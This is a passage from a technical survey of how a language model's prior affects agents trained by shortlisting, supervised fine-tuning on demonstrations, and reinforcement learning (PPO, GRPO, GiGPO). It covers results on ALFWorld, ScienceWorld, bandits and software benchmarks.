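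The final scores of 1.31 and 1.33 are nearly equal, so the shortlist did not noticeably limit performance here. But this kitchen offers at most eight actions at a time, all of them ordinary cooking steps, so five proposals leave out little. The agent also gets a new shortlist at every step, so an action missing from one can appear in the next if the state stays the same.

To save time, Yan and colleagues also stored the proposals for each observation and reused them. In the tomato task, this cut queries to the language model from 2,933 to 434 and training time from 31 minutes to 14. Fine-tuning a 7B model with TWOSOME took 60 minutes. Reuse even improved the results, but an action missing from the first shortlist for an observation stays excluded whenever that observation recurs.

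*SoftPipe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a restriction that did exclude the best known solution. The task is to choose a sequence of operations that prepares data for a classifier. An earlier system forbade using two operations of the same type, a rule set by its designers rather than by a language model. On one dataset, that system reached an accuracy of 0.946, while the best known sequence used two operations of the same type and reached 0.962.

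SoftPipe instead has a language model assign probabilities to the types of operation and adds the logarithm of this prior to learned scores, so a high learned score can outweigh a low prior probability. This is practical with 24 operations. Its convergence proof assumes that every action has a prior probability above zero, which a shortlist doesn't guarantee.

### A penalty in place of a shortlist

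The frozen model can also guide a second model that chooses the actions. Yan and colleagues trained a small version of Flan-T5 with PPO and added a KL penalty for moving away from the larger, frozen model's proposals. They compared penalty strengths of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the tomato task, and used 0.1 in the kitchen and 0.01 in ALFWorld.

The penalty's strength affected learning more than α did in the value-based agent. That agent can choose a different action from the language model's top choice as soon as the scores are good, whereas a fixed penalty keeps pulling the policy toward the language model's choices. On the same task, PPO earned more reward when restricted to the proposed actions than when trained with the penalty, although both agents learned to serve the dish.

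### Making the shortlist once

When the situation doesn't change between choices, the language model needs to propose candidates only once. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested this on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks from the same options and learns their average rewards. The language model names K candidates, and a standard algorithm called UCB1 then makes 1,000 choices among them. UCB1 scores each candidate by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks the more often it is tried, and picks the one with the highest score.

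In one task, the agent recommended films from a catalogue of 1,682 to each of 943 users. The table shows the total reward, out of a possible 1,000.

| Source of the shortlist | 10 films | 19 films |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 672 | 678 |
| Random films | 570 | 600 |
| One random film per genre | – | 617 |

Both models beat the simple baselines, but Mistral's longer list did worse than its shorter one. UCB1 has to try every candidate, so weak additions reduce the reward even when the algorithm learns to avoid them. Most of the rewards are estimates, because the dataset has about 100,000 ratings for 1.6 million user-film pairs.

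In another task, GPT-4o proposed titles for research papers from their abstracts, and the reward was each title's similarity to the real one. With five candidates, average rewards ranged from 0.68 to 0.83 across six fields of physics. A baseline that picked relevant titles from other papers scored between 0.39 and 0.52, though it was at a disadvantage because it couldn't write new titles.

In the same study, language models were less useful for learning from the rewards. The models received a record of past situations, actions and rewards and had to choose the best action in a new situation. On the harder versions, every model tested, including GPT-5.2, did worse than simple linear regression. This supports using the language model to propose actions and an ordinary algorithm to learn from the results. A later section covers training models to explore by themselves.

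### Putting probabilities in the prompt

A good choice may also depend on hidden facts and on how much checking them reduces the reward. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) adds probabilities for these facts to the prompt and lets the model work out what to do. Its simplest test has three boxes, one containing a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box or check one first, and each check multiplies the final reward by γ.

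Suppose the boxes contain the prize with probabilities 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28. Guessing the second box immediately is worth 0.68 on average. If γ = 0.2, checking that box first and then acting as well as possible is worth 0.19, so the agent should guess. If γ = 0.9, checking first is worth 0.87, so the agent should check.

Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of 100 such problems when the prompt left out the probabilities and in 94% when it included them. Part of this gain is expected because no agent could know which box was likeliest without being told. But the model also had to reason about the probabilities. With reasoning switched off, it followed the best strategy only 20% of the time, even with the probabilities in the prompt.

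In practice someone has to estimate the probabilities. For factual questions, where the agent could take a penalty to search for a document, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was. They then used the model's results on other questions to convert each stated confidence into the share of answers that were correct. This directly corrected overconfidence, cutting the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3.

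The effect on decisions was much smaller. Average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293 on the questions and from 0.229 to 0.240 on a task that required reading files in unknown formats.

Giving the agent confident but wrong probabilities is worse than giving it no information. Ding and colleagues showed this in the file task with a version of the agent they had also trained by reinforcement learning. It earned 0.269 with probabilities from their file-format predictor, 0.251 with equal probabilities for every format, and 0.203 with 95% assigned to a wrong format.

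### Actions the model never proposes

Reweighting cannot recover an action that the model never proposes. If an action has a prior probability of one in a million, an agent that draws shortlists of 15 proposals would need about 67,000 shortlists, on average, before the action appeared. Even a perfect value network would not reduce that number, because it scores only the actions on the shortlist.

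The prompt can matter more here than the scoring. Yan and colleagues listed the allowed actions in every prompt, and Che and colleagues found that a model rarely succeeds without such a list. Results obtained with a list are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work without one.

If there is a list of allowed actions, an engineer can have the agent choose from it at random some of the time. With 50 allowed actions and a tenth of choices made at random, the agent tries each action on average at least once every 500 choices, though many of the random moves are wasted. The learning target must also include these actions. Otherwise, the agent could find a good action by chance and learn its value, but the estimated values of the earlier states that led to it would not rise.

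This remedy is hard to apply without a list of allowed actions. *LaGO* (2026) notes that Yan and colleagues' method and related ones remain limited to text or to coarse sets of discrete actions. A robot arm has a continuous range of movements, and random ones will rarely amount to a useful skill, so someone may have to demonstrate the missing behaviour and train the model to reproduce it.

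## What does supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations change?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on recorded trajectories, called demonstrations, can make a model propose an action that it almost never proposed before. Each demonstrated token adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the training loss. A token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 and one with a probability of one half adds 0.7, so training most strongly corrects the model where it gave the demonstrated tokens the lowest probability.

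### The training text and the loss

Developers first write each trajectory out as one long text. In the salad kitchen, this would contain the task, a description of the room, the agent's first command, the kitchen's reply, the next command and so on. The model reads all of it, but the loss normally covers only the tokens that the agent wrote. If y₁, y₂, … are the tokens, A is the set of positions the agent wrote and θ stands for the weights, training minimises

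L(θ) = − (1/|A|) Σ log p_θ( yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ ), summed over the positions i in A.

The fine-tuning loss is the same cross-entropy used in pre-training, computed only on the agent's tokens. It has no reward term, so the model learns the wasted steps in a demonstration as thoroughly as the useful ones.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, treats leaving the environment's replies out of the loss as a strict rule, because the model doesn't control them. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule for SFT by training two models on 50,000 recorded command-line sessions, in which replies made up about 45% of the tokens. The smaller model solved 4.5% of new tasks per attempt when the loss left out the replies and 4.4% when it included them. The larger model solved 9.2% and 7.9%, respectively. The choice therefore made little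 difference right after SFT, but including the replies led to better results in most comparisons after later reinforcement learning. Training on actions alone also left the models worse at predicting the terminal's replies than before training, a small example of the forgetting that the next section compares between SFT and reinforcement learning.

Demonstrations can come from people. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) recorded a person steering a car in a racing game. Demonstrations can also come from a scripted expert, which may use information about the environment that the agent lacks. Developers of current agents rely heavily on demonstrations generated by other language models. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), for example, describes a set of about 430,000 trajectories,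 most generated by GLM-5.2.

Another option is to have a model, possibly the one to be trained, attempt many tasks and keep the attempts that pass an automatic check. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), at least one of three attempts succeeded on 838 tasks (27.9%), which gave 1,422 usable trajectories. This method supplies no demonstrations for the other 72% of tasks, where they are most needed.

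### What demonstrations correct

Fine-tuning on demonstrations most visibly changes the format of a model's replies. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, gave a 7B coding model descriptions of software bugs to fix. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote formatted reports instead of acting. After 500 demonstrations, it opened its replies as an agent would. After 1,000, under 1% of its first replies contained an edit or command within the 300 tokens allowed, and after 2,000, about a third did.

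Demonstrations can also show which tools exist and what to do under local rules. If every demonstrator carries the lettuce to the free cutting board, the model will learn to do the same. It may not learn that each board holds only one item, because no demonstration shows what happens when an agent puts lettuce on a full board. The demonstrations also don't show how to correct that mistake by taking the lettuce off again.

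### How small errors add up

Suppose a fine-tuned agent picks the expert's action 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance of 50 steps without a mistake is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the agent fails about two times in three when any mistake ruins the attempt. If mistakes can be repaired, the agent still has to repair them. Its 98% accuracy applies to states that the expert visited, and one mistake may take it to a state that appears in no demonstration.

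Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this concern into a bound. Let T be the number of steps and J(π) the expected total cost of policy π, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the average probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in the states the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The policy visits the same states as the expert until it first departs from the expert's actions, so the chance that it departs at all is at most Tε. After that, the worst case is a cost of 1 at each of up to T remaining steps. Multiplying the chance of departing by this maximum cost gives T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the bound for a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in the same state, and caps the extra cost at T. With 50 steps and ε = 0.02, T²ε is 50, which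 is already the maximum extra cost, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The table uses a smaller error rate, ε = 0.001. Its last column assumes that a mistake costs at most 2 if the expert takes over immediately.

| Steps | Chance of no mistake | Extra cost, worst case (T²ε) | Extra cost, if mistakes are repairable (2Tε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 82% | 40 | 0.4 |

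The last column has a stricter condition, which is that ε must be the error rate in the states the trained policy itself visits. Even if mistakes are repairable, the agent must have learned to repair them.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell point out that some problems do produce quadratic growth. In an example they take from Kääriäinen, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If its error rate is 2% when it is given the correct previous item, it would make an average of one mistake in 50 predictions. Their formula gives an average of 14.6 mistakes in 50 when the program has to use its own previous predictions, because each error makes the predictions after it wrong until another error cancels it.

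### Is quadratic growth unavoidable?

The bound takes the error rate per step as given, but training may achieve a lower rate when demonstrations are longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove this for the logarithmic loss that SFT uses. They assume a deterministic expert, a set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and the same parameters at every step. With n demonstrations and a total reward of at most R, the shortfall from the expert is at most proportional to

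R × log|Π| / n.

The formula for the shortfall does not include the number of steps, T, because a longer demonstration gives more examples from which to fit the same parameters. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step can earn up to 1, the maximum total reward, R, equals T, and the shortfall grows linearly with T. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

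Language models share their weights across steps, but the other two assumptions are doubtful for many agents. A scripted expert that knows where the mug is will walk straight to it, and no policy that sees only the agent's observations can do that reliably. A language model that samples its actions is not deterministic. Foster, Block and Misra prove that when an expert acts partly at random and every step earns a reward, quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

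*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) also found direct evidence of the problem in language-model agents. It compared embeddings of fine-tuned agents' trajectories with those of expert trajectories, and the mismatch grew as attempts went on.

The classic remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced:

1. Train a policy on the expert's trajectories.
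2. Let the trained policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything and repeat.

The expert now labels the states that follow the agent's own mistakes, which is similar to the remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose for self-delusion. In recent versions for language models, the student and the expert both act in the same attempt. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, the student starts the attempt and the expert finishes it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes their turns and reports consistent gains for software-engineering agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both methods need an expert available while the student acts, so a fixed archive of recordings is not enough.

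### Does pre-training make imitation work better?

Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, compared a fine-tuned GPT-2 with networks that had no language pre-training. They converted the goal, the visible objects and the agent's past actions into text, fed this to GPT-2 and trained a new output component to predict the expert's next action. The expert was a planning program given the requirements and effects of every action.

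One study trained GPT-2 and other networks on 20,000 demonstrations in VirtualHome, then tested them on goals that combined familiar parts in new ways. For example, training might include goals about plates and goals about fridges, but never the goal of putting a plate in a fridge. GPT-2 completed 58% of these tasks, which the paper reports as a 43.6% improvement over the other networks. The paper uses "%" for percentage points elsewhere, so the best of the other networks probably completed about 15%.

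Most of that gain did not come from pre-training, as the paper's own controls show. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Version of the policy | Familiar kinds of task | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained GPT-2, fine-tuned | 87.6 | 58.2 |
| Same network, trained from scratch | 90.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-2 frozen, other parts trained | 51.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned, each input averaged into one vector | 74.0 | 2.0 |

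Pre-training added 11 points on new combinations but nothing on familiar tasks. The network's ability to process its inputs as a sequence mattered far more than pre-training.

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 benefited from the meaning of the words. They replaced every word with an arbitrary one, so a goal about a fork and a table became meaningless. With 500 demonstrations, the success rate on new combinations was 22.2% with ordinary text and 18.6% with the replaced words. With 20,000 demonstrations, the rates were 58.2% and 58.8%. Given enough examples, fine-tuning evidently taught GPT-2 the new vocabulary.

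This agrees with the motor-control experiments, where much of the benefit did not depend on language. But the new output component kept the policy from using GPT-2's own probabilities for the words of a command, and Carta and colleagues found that their agent's fast start depended on such probabilities. The test may therefore understate how much word knowledge helps an agent that writes its commands.

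In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the advantage of fine-tuned GPT-2 over the environment's original network depended heavily on the amount of data. On the task of putting one object next to another, GPT-2 succeeded 11.1% of the time and the original network 14.3% after training on 100 demonstrations. With 500, GPT-2 reached 93.0% and the original network 16.8%. With 10,000, both exceeded 97%.

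### Turning failed attempts into demonstrations

Li and colleagues also trained agents without expert demonstrations. The agent acts partly at random and partly according to its current policy, and usually fails. Suppose it should put milk in the fridge but puts an apple on the kitchen table instead. A program extracts the useful part of the attempt and relabels its goal as "put an apple on the kitchen table", so that part becomes a correct demonstration of a different task. The agent learns to imitate these relabelled attempts, then acts again with the improved policy.

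The relabelling agent succeeded on 46.7% of familiar tasks and 25.5% of new combinations. PPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the earlier experiments, never succeeded when it trained the same main network from scratch. When it started from the relabelling agent's policy, it reached 53.7% and 27.8%. Imitation gave PPO successful attempts to learn from, which it could not find on its own. These scores are not comparable with those of the agents that had an expert, because the tasks differed in difficulty.

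Relabelling has two practical limits. An agent can learn only from goals it reaches by accident, and someone has to write rules to identify what it has achieved. It is simple to write a rule that checks whether an apple is on a table, but it would be much harder to write one that checks whether a program is well designed.

### A case where imitation did worse

Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built *ScienceWorld*, a text environment with 30 kinds of elementary science task, such as melting a substance or testing whether a fork conducts electricity. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, already trained to answer science questions, on 211,092 examples from scripted experts. They compared this model with DRRN, the small text agent from the grid-world experiments, which here had 1.5 million parameters and learned by trial and error. Scores run from 0 to 1.

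| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DRRN, 1.5 million parameters | trial and error | 0.17 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | imitation | 0.08 |
| T5, imitation that also takes future rewards as input | imitation | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 shortlist with a small learned scorer | imitation, then trial and error | 0.05 |

The T5 model that imitated actions alone beat DRRN on only two of the 30 tasks, finding a living thing and finding an animal. When asked to find a non-living thing, it scored 0.19, while an agent choosing at random among valid actions scored 0.63.

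Wang and colleagues conclude that learning by interaction can be more efficient than a large model's training on static text. Their experiment supports this for the agents they built, but it does not isolate the effect of interaction. DRRN only had to choose from a list of valid commands, whereas T5 had to write its own, and the software executed the highest-ranked one that was valid. T5's commands were often invalid or useless, so SFT had not fully corrected even the action format. T5 also saw only the current and previous observations and its last action, which was too little to keep track of a long experiment.

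Rewards help explain why trial and error worked in ScienceWorld but failed in VirtualHome. ScienceWorld gives partial credit for up to 15 optional steps per task, such as turning on the stove, so an agent can improve before it completes an experiment. In VirtualHome, PPO received rewards only rarely. Even in ScienceWorld, DRRN reached a poor score of 0.17 after 100,000 steps in each of eight parallel copies of the environment. All these models are far weaker than current ones, so the result is a reason for caution about imitation but little evidence of what a large model can do now.

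### Learning to use examples in the prompt

SFT can also train a model to adapt to tasks it has not seen in training. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on optimal trajectories from up to 3,200 related tasks, training only a low-rank update. For each new task, the prompt contained two optimal trajectories, and the model then acted without further training. The fine-tuning loss covered every token, including observations and rewards, unlike the usual agent loss.

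In the main task, the agent has an energy level from 0 to 9. Working earns a reward in proportion to that level but may lower it, while charging carries a small penalty but may raise the level. The chance that an action changes the level varies between tasks. The researchers measured the optimality gap, the percentage of the best achievable reward that a policy fails to earn. The last column gives results for DPT, a transformer trained from scratch on the same trajectories.

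| Steps | Random play | Llama-2 with examples only | Llama-2 after SFT | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6 | 15.9 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 49.6 | 31.1 | 15 | 26 |
| 15 | 46.4 | 43.2 | 15 | 43 |

At 15 steps, the examples barely helped without fine-tuning, and SFT cut the gap by nearly two thirds. Training on more tasks also helped, lowering the gap at 15 steps from about 30% with 100 tasks to 15% with 3,200.

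In a harder version, the agent received the correct energy reading only some of the time. At ten steps, the gap was 16% when half the readings were correct and 9% when all were. The case with all readings correct appears to be the same problem as the ten-step row in the table, where the gap was 15%, so small differences between these results may not mean much. The method also stayed roughly 10 points ahead of DPT when the agent had to allow for several possible models of the environment. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because DPT and Llama-2 also differ in other ways.

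The theory in the paper covers a much simpler system. It has one attention layer without the usual non-linear step, and tasks in which the optimal value of an action is a weighted sum of d known features. The prompt supplies M examples, each with features xᵢ and the true optimal value yᵢ. After training, the layer predicts the value of an action with features x as

Q̂(x) = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ × (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

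The matrix Γ approaches the covariance matrix Λ of the features as training sequences get longer, and the formula then comes close to ordinary least-squares regression. The expected squared error is at most

(d+1) tr(Λ)/M + (1 + 2d + d²κ) tr(Λ)/N²,

where N is the number of examples in a training sequence, tr(Λ) is the features' total variance and κ measures how unevenly that variance is spread. The first term shrinks with more examples in the prompt, and the second with longer training sequences. If future rewards count in full, an agent that picks the highest predicted value loses at most 2T√(C × error) over T steps.

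The factor C measures how much larger the error is in states the agent itself reaches. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian assume that C is limited, which leaves out much of the compounding-error problem. They also assume that the prompt contains optimal action values, whereas Llama-2 received only observations, actions and rewards in the experiments. Their theory shows how an attention layer could use examples in this way, but it is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model does.

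The method's greatest practical limit is its need for an expert at test time. When the prompt contained trajectories from random play, the gap rose to about 20% at every length, from 3% in the five-step case. The same limit applies to a second experiment, in which the agent had to reach a hidden goal on a ten-by-ten grid. It earned 95% of the expert's reward, but its prompt contained the expert's routes to that goal. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent can learn the goal from a demonstration. A later section covers models trained to imitate algorithms that explore. The authors hope to use the method for medical treatment decisions, where optimal policies are much harder to compute than in a ten-level energy problem.

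### How many demonstrations, and which ones?

For software agents, more demonstrations have brought large gains. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the share of software issues that an agent resolved rose from 6.2% without demonstrations to 57.8% with 60,000, though the gains levelled off after 48,000. The agent also needed about 94 turns instead of 115. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of training steps doubled.

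The choice of tasks can matter as much as the number of demonstrations. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 sources of tasks by fine-tuning the same 8B model on 10,000 trajectories from each. The resulting agents solved between 0% and about 32% of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The best source for these issues was not the best for command-line tasks, but a mixture of the top four sources did well on both.

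The strongest model was the worst of five teachers. Students of GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 11.9% over three benchmarks, compared with 18.2% for students of the weaker GLM-4.7. The paper does not establish why. A strong model's solutions may skip steps that a small student needs to see. Keeping only trajectories with at least five turns improved the students, even with the amount of training text held equal. Longer attempts may also contain more mistakes and repairs, which flawless demonstrations lack.

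More attempts at the same tasks eventually stopped helping, with no clear difference between about 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. When the researchers instead used a language model to write over 21,000 variants of 997 of the tasks, the same increase in trajectories added 7.7 points on SWE-bench issues and 5.0 on command-line tasks. With the full 100,000 trajectories, a 32B model averaged 44.8% over seven benchmarks, up from 22.8% before fine-tuning. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), by contrast, found that more attempts per task worked as well as more tasks. The results are compatible if repetition stops helping only at larger scales.

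*LIMI* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on 78 carefully chosen demonstrations scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, well above models trained on sets up to 128 times larger. The larger sets also differed in content, so more demonstrations of the same kind might still have helped. A small set may be enough when the model already has the skills and only has to learn when to use them, but it cannot cover many unfamiliar rules.

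Han compared the effects of data quantity and quality within a single collection of software trajectories. Doubling a random sample from 500 to 1,000 lowered the loss on held-out demonstrations by 12.6%, while choosing the best 500 instead of a random 500 lowered it by only 0.7%. Keeping only successful attempts did not help. At 2,000 demonstrations, choosing by quality lowered the loss by 3.6% on test trajectories that ranked highest on the same quality score, but made almost no difference on randomly chosen ones. Han used loss because 7B models solve about 1% of these tasks, too few to compare success rates. A low loss shows that a model predicts the demonstrator well in the demonstrator's states, but by the compounding-error argument, the agent may still fail when it acts alone.

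## How does reinforcement learning on task reward change the prior?

Reinforcement learning on task reward trains an agent in the states it reaches itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses the states its demonstrators reached. The agent can therefore practise recovering from its own mistakes. After each round of scored attempts, an update makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely and those from low-scoring attempts less likely. The updated policy then makes the next round of attempts.

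In the ALFWorld setup of *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), training runs for 250 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. An attempt can last up to 50 steps, so the full run uses 32,000 attempts and up to 1.6 million steps. The model generates all of them itself, starting with the prior as its policy.

### From a score to an update

PPO, the method behind GLAM and TWOSOME, bases each update on the advantage A. This is an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual result from the same state, which a separate value network predicts. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that made the attempt. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

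min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A ),

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. A common choice for ε is 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but going further adds nothing. With a negative advantage, the benefit of lowering the probability stops at 0.08. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a token the wrong way. If the token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.05, the formula uses the unclipped ρ, so raising the probability again still increases the objective.

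The clip restrains a single round of updates, and the next round starts from the new probabilities. If a token's probability grew by 20% each round, it would rise from one in a million to one half in 72 rounds. But this growth can't begin until the agent samples the token.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipped objective but drops the value network. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

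| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The update strongly reinforces a success that is rare among the eight attempts at a task. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so all advantages are zero and the task adds nothing to the update except any KL penalty.

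GRPO's group comparison may matter less than its popularity suggests. In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on two sets of maths problems. They used one attempt per problem and the raw reward in place of an advantage. Accuracy on new problems rose by 0 to 60 percentage points, depending on the model and the problem set. GRPO's advantages added 0 to 10 points, and raising the number of attempts from 1 to 64 added 4 to 17.

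OLMo had both the smallest and the largest gain in the first range. It gained nothing on MATH, the harder set, where it started at 19%, but 60 points on grade-school problems, where it started at zero. A model that can solve a fifth of the harder problems can surely solve some easy ones, so OLMo was probably giving its answers in the wrong format at first. Much of the 60-point gain may therefore come from correcting the format.

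### Groups in which every attempt fails

At a success rate of 0.001, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.999⁸) of containing a success. If the rate stayed that low throughout the ALFWorld training described above, only about 32 of the 4,000 groups would contribute to training. At a success rate of 0.1, 57% would.

Che and colleagues' untrained model succeeded in only 0.15% of attempts at ALFWorld tasks with two objects, even with the allowed actions listed. At that rate, at most 1.2% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

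In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this dependence. The task was to apply a sequence of two to four operations to a five-digit string. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, sampled 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems, and then ran the same GRPO training on every version. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded for one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

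| Supervised training before GRPO | Before GRPO (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations, separately | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 | 45.2 |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 | 98.8 |

The version in the first row performed each operation perfectly on its own but never combined them correctly, so GRPO had no success to reinforce. Across all three models, nine versions started with no successes on the test problems, and eight of them gained nothing. The ninth, a version of Gemma, went from zero to 47.6%. Before training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was evidently enough for GRPO to improve it. All nine versions that started with some success on the test problems improved.

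Training on very hard problems can even make a model less accurate. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained small models on a single maths problem at a time. Accuracy on a test set rose sharply when the problem was moderately difficult, but dropped drastically when the model initially solved it less than 5% of the time. Using GRPO's advantages reduced the risk of such a drop.

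A few demonstrations can supply the missing successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 attempts at each maths problem to find those a model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, ran GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Varying the agent's plans instead of its individual actions can also lead to a first success. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) report that this let agents learn tasks that were too hard for the base model.

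### Which of fifty steps earned the reward?

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent wanders around the kitchen for 20 steps and then serves the dish, the wandering steps get the same +1.73 advantage as the cooking steps. If it cooks perfectly but then drops the plate, the cooking steps get −0.58. Working out which steps contributed to the outcome is called credit assignment.

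Comparing attempts at the same task solves part of the problem. For the group with two successes and six failures, we can add up the advantages of all attempts that contain a particular action.

| Action appears in | Sum of advantages | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 successes, 3 of 6 failures | +1.73 | more likely |
| 1 of 2 successes, 3 of 6 failures | 0 | no change |
| 1 of 2 successes, 5 of 6 failures | −1.15 | less likely |

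The sum is proportional to the action's share among successes minus its share among failures. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses this expression to explain how GRPO selects useful steps. In this simplified picture, the sum should average zero for an action that makes no difference to success. But with eight attempts of up to 50 steps each, many useless actions will appear more often in the successes than in the failures by chance. The outcome of an attempt carries at most one bit of information, however many steps the agent took.

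GiGPO, the method of *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), adds a comparison between single steps. As *State2State* (2026) explains, it looks for states that several attempts at the same task happened to reach, and compares the actions the agent took there. The advantage of a step becomes

A(step) = A(whole attempt) + ω × A(among steps from the same state),

where ω sets the weight of the second term. Suppose three of the eight attempts reach the same closed fridge. Two open it and later succeed, while one walks away and later fails. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the comparison among these three gives +0.71 for each opening and −1.41 for walking away. With ω = 1, walking away gets −1.99 in total, while the other steps of that failed attempt keep their −0.58. No extra attempts are necessary, because the method only regroups the ones it already has.

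After this training, the paper's smaller model completed 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 65.0% of WebShop purchases. The larger model completed 90.8% and 72.8%, respectively. As a rough comparison, Che and colleagues' untrained 7B model won 11.5% of ALFWorld games with the actions listed.

Matching states can mislead when the agent sees only part of its environment. The agent may stand at the same fridge in two attempts but have already found the drawers empty in only one, so the same action may be sensible in only one of them. *AdaStep* (2026) describes a successor, HGPO, that also uses the preceding history to form groups. The comparison also requires states to recur, which is more likely in a small household game than on the open web.

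Other methods use a language model to score individual steps or tokens. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), a separate model judges whether each step made progress, so repeated or useless steps score low. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own model writes a few notes on what went wrong in a finished attempt. With these notes in its prompt, the same model then rates every token of new attempts, which the agent makes without the notes. Qwen3-8B trained this way reached 76.8% on ALFWorld and 64.7% on WebShop, with about a quarter of GRPO's total computation. However, if the model misunderstands why an attempt failed, that error carries over into the ratings it trains on.

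### New abilities, or existing ones made more likely?

If reinforcement learning only reweights behaviour that the model already produces, the prior limits what the final agent can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models' pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The problems covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

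The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

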